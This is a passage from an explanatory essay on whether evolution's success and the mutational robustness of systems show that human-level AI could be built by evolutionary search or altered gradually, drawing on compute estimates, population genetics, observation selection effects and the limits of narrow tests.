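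Her main point is that the most intelligent people could have a better copy of the same design as everyone else, rather than a better design. She compares human brains to a yard of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. If one is slow because its fuel tank is broken, an afternoon's work might make it fast. An inventor whose first car reaches two miles an hour cannot expect a similar improvement from an afternoon's work, because the broken rocket car already has nearly all the design work a fast car needs.

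Harmful mutations could cause much of the variation in human intelligence. If so, the range of intelligence depends on how quickly mutations arise and how quickly selection removes them, and it would be similar whether improving on the human brain was easy or nearly impossible. Grace allows an exception if the harm from a typical mutation is closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent brain.

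The estimates by Zhu and colleagues make it possible to check whether mutations could produce enough variation. A target of 1.32% of the genome is about 40 million positions. Everyone has two copies of each, so at a rate of 1.25 in 100 million, each person is born with about one new mutation that affects a given brain-related trait. Suppose such a mutation costs its carriers 1% of their children. It then lasts for about 100 generations on average, so a typical person carries about 100 of them. If each one shifts test scores by 0.05 standard deviations, together they account for

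$$100 \times 0.05^2 = 0.25$$

or a quarter of all the variation in scores. The 1% and the 0.05 are only illustrative, but they show that a modest flow of mutations is enough to maintain a wide range of ability. The calculation also contains nothing about how hard it would be to design a better brain, as Grace's argument requires.

It is much less certain whether the mutations that matter for cognition mostly break genes. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that rare variants in protein-coding DNA explain only about 1% of the variation in adult cognitive performance. Removing that variation would reduce the standard deviation of IQ from 15 points to about 14.9. Broken genes cause many cases of severe disability, but the variants of this kind that researchers can measure explain very little of the difference between average and brilliant people.

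Common variants explain more of the variation, about 16% in van den Berg and colleagues' study. But they do not fit very well with the idea that mutations lower cognition by breaking something. In Zhu and colleagues' model, a new mutation is as likely to raise a trait as to lower it, and selection removes it either way because it moves some trait away from its optimum. If so, a person with a high score would have a lucky mixture of small changes in both directions, rather than fewer faults.

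Studies of twins and siblings attribute 60% to 80% of the variation in general intelligence to genetic differences. The environment accounts for much of the rest. Researchers can trace a much smaller share of the variation to known genetic variants. Rare variants outside genes could account for part of the gap, and many of them could be harmful.

Grace's conclusion holds despite these doubts because it does not require most of the variation to come from broken genes. Mutations that raise scores as often as they lower them would also produce a range whose width depends on mutation and selection, not on how hard the design is. The width of the human range is therefore weak evidence that AI would cross it quickly. It isn't evidence that AI would cross it slowly either, since the same range would appear either way.

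## How far the evidence extends to human-level cognition

People sometimes combine the evidence about evolution and robustness into a single argument:

1. Mutation and selection produced human intelligence.
2. Evolved systems tolerate most small changes.
3. Genetic algorithms can solve hard problems.
4. Therefore mutation and selection could produce human-level cognition in a computer, and people could alter such a system gradually without breaking it.

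The last line contains two conclusions, and neither implies the other. A human-level system might tolerate almost any small change and still be far too rare for mutation and selection to find, or it might break easily and still be found.

### The evolutionary argument for AI

The roboticist Hans Moravec began arguing in the 1970s that evolution gives us reason to expect human-level AI. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it, and he thinks intelligent animals likewise show that intelligent machines are possible. He also expects engineers to work much faster than evolution because they can plan ahead. The largest nervous systems doubled in mass about every 15 million years, and he estimates that machines grow more complex 10 million times as fast.

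The philosopher David Chalmers gave a simpler version of the argument in 2010. He reasoned that since evolution produced human intelligence by purely mechanical means, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of this argument. The first treats evolution only as evidence about how hard the problem is. If a blind process solved it, capable engineers should be able to solve it too, by any method. The second expects engineers to repeat what evolution did by running genetic algorithms on fast enough computers. The roboticist Alan Winfield (2014) explains that this approach is attractive because nobody would have to understand how human intelligence works. It would require an enormous amount of computation.

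### The computation needed to repeat evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated this computation by counting neurons, since testing a candidate mind plausibly means simulating its brain as it develops and learns. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. Giving each of them the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10²⁴ neurons, and a further factor of ten allows for all other animals. To simulate a billion years of these neurons in a single year, a computer would need a speed of

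$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c \ \text{operations per second}$$

where c is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to simulate one neuron for one second. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 and an electrically realistic one about 1.2 million. Allowing for more abstract and more detailed models, c could be anywhere from about 1 to 10¹⁰, so the speed would be 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (Shulman and Bostrom give the lower figure as 10³¹, which does not match their own inputs.) A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, which makes the total 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

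The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra later made a similar estimate, whose formula Sempere (2022) quotes in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*. She multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation that all living nervous systems do in a second, about 10²⁵ operations, to get 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra treats this as an upper limit on the computation human-level AI would need, but Sempere objects that a simulation would also have to include the animals' environment, which evolution did not have to simulate. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) gets about 10⁵⁰ by also counting the work cells do when they copy genes into RNA and make proteins.

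AI developers rarely disclose how much computation they use. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Runs in 2026 may have been larger, but probably not by much. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, as the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov uses a guess of 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0, one of the larger Claude models.

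A whole data centre could do more if it worked on nothing else. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the data centre of that name has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, widely used AI chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain over 30 years, at Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ per second | 10²⁴ |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
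| Colossus 2 at full speed for a year | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| The same (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Human evolution, including RNA and protein production | 10⁵⁰ |

Cotra's estimate of evolution's total computation is 200 trillion times the computation that went into Grok 4. Colossus 2 would need about two trillion years to perform that much.

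Engineers could avoid much of this work. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection went toward things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Larger brains also use more energy and delay maturity, so more intelligent animals often had no more offspring. And the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Engineers could select for reasoning directly and filter out mutations that they know to be fatal. Shulman and Bostrom say this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 14 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's figure close to the size of current training runs, while a reduction of five would leave it a billion times too large. This range is too wide to show whether a well-designed evolutionary search is feasible.

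### Evolution as a slow designer

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, uses two standard results from genetics to show how slowly evolution works. Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers a fraction s more children than others have, in a population of N. Then

$$P(\text{spreads to everyone}) \approx 2s \qquad \text{generations needed} \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

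A 3% advantage is large for a single mutation, but it gives the mutation only a 6% chance of spreading. If the mutation does spread, it takes about 768 generations to reach everyone in a population of 100,000.

Adaptations with several interdependent parts are harder still. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals who also have mutation A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. In practice, B spreads only once A is common. A programmer, by contrast, can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because people can make one part anticipating another.

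Readers raised several objections in the comments. Many useful mutations can spread at the same time, so a species does not wait 768 generations for each improvement. A small advantage in performance can also lead to many more offspring, as when a slightly faster animal wins every race. And on a computer, each generation may take so little computation that needing many of them hardly matters.

Artificial evolution can also spread a good variant much faster than nature. If a genetic algorithm picks each parent as the better of two random candidates, its best program can take over a population of 100,000 in about 20 generations. So Yudkowsky's numbers fit animals and plants better than they fit evolutionary search on computers. His point about interdependent parts applies to both and agrees with the results on NK landscapes, where small groups of interacting sites block the path to better genotypes.

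A commenter on the essay put the practical limit of genetic algorithms at about 37 lines of code. AlphaEvolve has since evolved hundreds of lines, but it uses a language model that can plan several connected changes at once, an ability that Yudkowsky says evolution lacks.

If evolution is such a poor design method, its success is much more encouraging for engineers with better methods than for anyone who plans to rely on random mutation.

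### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily unlikely to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that human-level intelligence appears on most planets that have life with the possibility that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Either way, everyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, we cannot simply infer from our own existence that intelligence was easy to evolve.

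How much we can infer depends on an unresolved dispute about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of them, and you learn that your room number is ten or lower.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Before you learn your number, heads and tails are equally likely. A low number is certain after heads but has only a 1% chance after tails, so learning that yours is low raises the probability of heads to 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more people. Tails therefore starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and learning that your number is low makes them equally likely.

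Applied to evolution, SIA favours common intelligence by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because many more observers like us would exist if intelligence were common. Even if the biological evidence made rare intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely, someone who accepts SIA should still give odds of a trillion to one that intelligence is not that rare. No realistic evidence could overturn this conclusion, which makes it hard to accept unless one already believes SIA. Under SSA, our existence doesn't settle how common intelligence is, so the answer has to come from the details of Earth's history.

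### Evidence from other animals and from timing

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, in our own lineage. If similar abilities also evolved in other lineages, luck in ours cannot explain them.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and resembled a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without being trained to.

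*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes cases such as crows and octopuses as unbiased evidence, which is a little too strong. As Shulman and Bostrom note, these animals all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and they may have inherited something less visible that large brains need. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins that a common ancestor already had. Crow and octopus brains might also work in ways that could never scale up to human-level reasoning.

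Biologists disagree about how much luck the evolution of human-like intelligence required. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) contrasts Simon Conway Morris, who considers such intelligence a probable result of evolution, with Nick Lane, who argues that complex life first required two simple cells to merge. If that merger was very unlikely, most planets with life would never produce intelligence. This would not matter much for AI, though, because engineers don't need to repeat the merger.

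The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth provides a different kind of evidence. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that there is no reason to expect the typical time for intelligence to evolve to be close to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, most civilisations would appear early in their planet's history, and ours did not. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, so most Earth-like planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

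This counts against easy evolution, but the same timing also limits the number of very unlikely steps. Suppose intelligence requires n such steps in a fixed order. The chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed within the habitable period T, the share that have finished by time t is therefore

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}$$

For Earth, t/T is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, about 21% of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did. With 20 steps, about 1% would, and with 100, fewer than one in a billion. Earth's history is therefore unlikely to contain dozens of hard steps. Under the model, it is also very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared a common ancestor.

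But the calculation does not limit how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson compares the steps to locks that people have one hour to pick by trial and error. We hear only about the people who succeed. A lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years will both seem to have taken about 15 minutes, because every slower attempt ran out of time. Likewise, a single step with almost no chance of happening would leave the same record as a moderately unlikely one.

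Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument, but not severely. Their evidence is strongest for the evolution from the first nervous systems to animals such as crows. It is weaker for the origin of neurons and for the final step to human-level reasoning, because each happened only once as far as anyone knows.

### What gradient training shows

The best evidence that people can build such abilities now comes from AI rather than evolution. Developers have built AI systems that write software and solve scientific problems, mainly by training neural networks with gradients. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it skills such as coding and solving science problems. Both stages normally use gradients to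 calculate how to change the weights.

This success supports the version of the argument about how hard the problem is. It does little to support the version about genetic algorithms, because a gradient, which gives a direction for every weight, contains far more information than a mutant's score, which is a single number. A random step in a large model goes almost entirely in irrelevant directions, and random changes have mainly helped language models already built by gradient training.

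Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they start with the products of human thought, which evolution did not have. For this reason, the gap between 5 × 10²⁶ and 10⁴¹ operations does not measure how much more efficient gradients are than mutations. The gap also depends on whether one thinks intelligence comes mostly from learning or from the design of the learner. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* contrasts the evolution estimate, which assumes that it comes mostly from the design, with an estimate based on a single human lifetime, which assumes that it comes mostly from learning.

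*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that evolution produced the human brain without gradient descent, a designer or a training pipeline. This shows that gradients are not necessary in principle, but evolution also had a whole planet of organisms and hundreds of millions of years.

### Passing a test and keeping general competence

Whether people could alter a human-level system gradually without breaking it depends on what counts as breaking it. A sorting program performs one task, and a good set of tests can check nearly all of it. General cognition includes arithmetic, planning, following a conversation, recognising a bad argument, guessing what someone else wants and many other abilities, and no practical test covers them all.

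Suppose a system has 500 independent abilities, and a mutation has a 1% chance of altering each one. The chance that it alters none of them is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$$

or about 0.7%. The average mutation alters five.

Now suppose a test checks only ten of the abilities. About 90% of mutants pass, because 0.99¹⁰ is 0.904. An experimenter would report a mutational robustness, R, of 0.90, although R for the whole system is 0.007. Passing also reveals little about the other 490 abilities, which still have only a 0.7% chance of all being intact.

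The same arithmetic applies to organs that depend on many genes. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of an eye that needs at least 100 genes, and perhaps 1,000, each present in 99% of the population. If the genes were distributed independently, 37% of individuals would have a full set of 100, but only 0.004% would have a full set of 1,000.

A mutation can alter an ability without ruining it. If a typical mutation made each of the five abilities it alters only slightly worse, the system would work almost as well as before. Most common genetic variants have tiny effects on human cognition, and most small random changes to a language model's weights have tiny effects on the model. The 0.7% is therefore the chance of no change at all, and it could be very low even in a system that almost never fails.

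### When abilities share the same parts

Real abilities are not independent. Reading a contract and following a recipe both use language and memory, and people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many AI benchmarks into a single scale, which would make little sense if a model's scores were unrelated. But a correlation between abilities across models does not show that mutating one model affects its abilities together. Noise that improved a language model on one task often made it worse on another.

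To see the effect of correlation, suppose that abilities come in groups of equal size, and that all the abilities in a group depend on one shared part. A mutation has a 1% chance of altering each part, and altering a part alters every ability in its group.

| How the 500 abilities depend on parts | Mutations that alter none | Average number altered | Average number altered, if any are |
|---|---|---|---|
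| 500 separate parts | 0.7% | 5 | 5 |
| 50 parts with 10 abilities each | 60.5% | 5 | 13 |
| 10 parts with 50 abilities each | 90.4% | 5 | 52 |
| 1 part with all 500 | 99% | 5 | 500 |

R rises from 0.007 to 0.99, while the average number of altered abilities stays at five. Sharing parts makes damage rarer but more widespread when it occurs. The bottom row is better for someone who needs one mutated copy to work. It is riskier for someone who plans to make a thousand changes without checking them, because about ten of those changes would affect every ability.

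Shared parts also make tests more informative. With ten groups of 50 abilities, a test that checks one ability from each group detects every alteration. If all ten questions concern the same group, the test misses any change to the other nine.

The human genome is clearly closer to the correlated case. Zhu and colleagues estimated that 1.32% of positions can affect a typical brain-related trait. If the sets of positions affecting 500 such traits were independent, 99.9% of random mutations would affect at least one trait. But only about 10% of the genome appears to be functional, so roughly 90% of mutations probably affect none. The functional positions must therefore each affect many traits.

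### A long series of changes

A gradual alteration consists of many mutations, and errors that the tests miss can accumulate. In the earlier example of 500 independent abilities, developers might mutate the system repeatedly, keeping a change only if the ten tested abilities stay intact. After 100 accepted changes, those ten still work exactly as before. Each of the other 490 has a 37% chance of being untouched (0.99¹⁰⁰), so on average about 310 of them have changed.

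Schulte and colleagues applied 250 successive mutations to a sorting program, and it still sorted correctly. Their tests checked the program's only function, and a general system would need far broader tests to get the same protection.

Language models already have one broad measure, pretraining loss, which is the average error in predicting text. Many abilities contribute to it because text concerns almost everything. But the average may barely change when a model loses a rare ability. Suppose an ability matters for one word in 100,000, and losing it raises the error on those words by 5 units, when the usual average is about 2. The overall average rises by 0.00005, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to be honest and helpful as well as to write code. Damage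 to those traits might not appear in the loss at all.

Natural selection tests people more broadly, over whole lifetimes and in many situations. But its results are noisy, and it does not preserve abilities that don't affect how many surviving children people have.

### Why tolerance can slow improvement

A change that does little harm usually does little good either. In the formulas that Yudkowsky cites, a mutation with a smaller advantage is less likely to spread and takes longer to do so. If a more robust design shrinks the advantage of a useful mutation from 3% to 0.3%, its chance of spreading falls from 6% to 0.6%, and the time it needs rises from 768 generations to about 7,700.

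Engineers can copy a better candidate as soon as they find it, which removes the delay in spreading, but they still have to recognise that it is better. If a system answers about half the questions on a test correctly, they would need roughly 20,000 questions for each version to distinguish an improvement of one percentage point from luck. For a tenth of a point they would need 2 million, because the number of questions required is proportional to the inverse square of the improvement. Giving both versions the same questions reduces these numbers, but they still rise steeply as the improvements shrink.

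Neutral changes may eventually make up for some of this disadvantage by leading a population to new variants, as Andreas Wagner argued. But that takes many generations, and each generation needs a way to score its candidates.

### Small programs with cheap scores

Genetic programming has done best on compact programs that can be scored quickly and automatically. Shulman and Bostrom note that scoring typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary search, and scoring general cognition could take a very large amount.

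The computation needed to test a mutation depends on what the mutation changes. If it changes the weights of a trained network, the developer only has to test the result. If it changes the program that trains the network, the developer has to train a new network for each candidate. Training 1,000 candidates at 10²⁶ operations each would take Colossus 2 about two years at full speed. By comparison, AutoNumerics-Zero could try more than a million sets of constants for a single program. Researchers can save computation by testing changes on small networks first, but they then have to assume that what helps a small network will also help a large one.

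Robustness may not carry over from small systems to large ones. Larger systems tolerated changes better among Langdon's trees and among language models, apparently for different reasons, but size made little difference in ordinary software. A human-level system could follow any of these patterns, depending on how many other parts each part affects and how many abilities rely on it.

Failures can also take longer to detect in larger systems. If a mutation ruins a ten-operation program for computing 2ˣ, a thousand test inputs will almost certainly expose the failure within a fraction of a second. But a general system that lost a rarely used ability might work for years before anyone needed that ability and discovered the loss.
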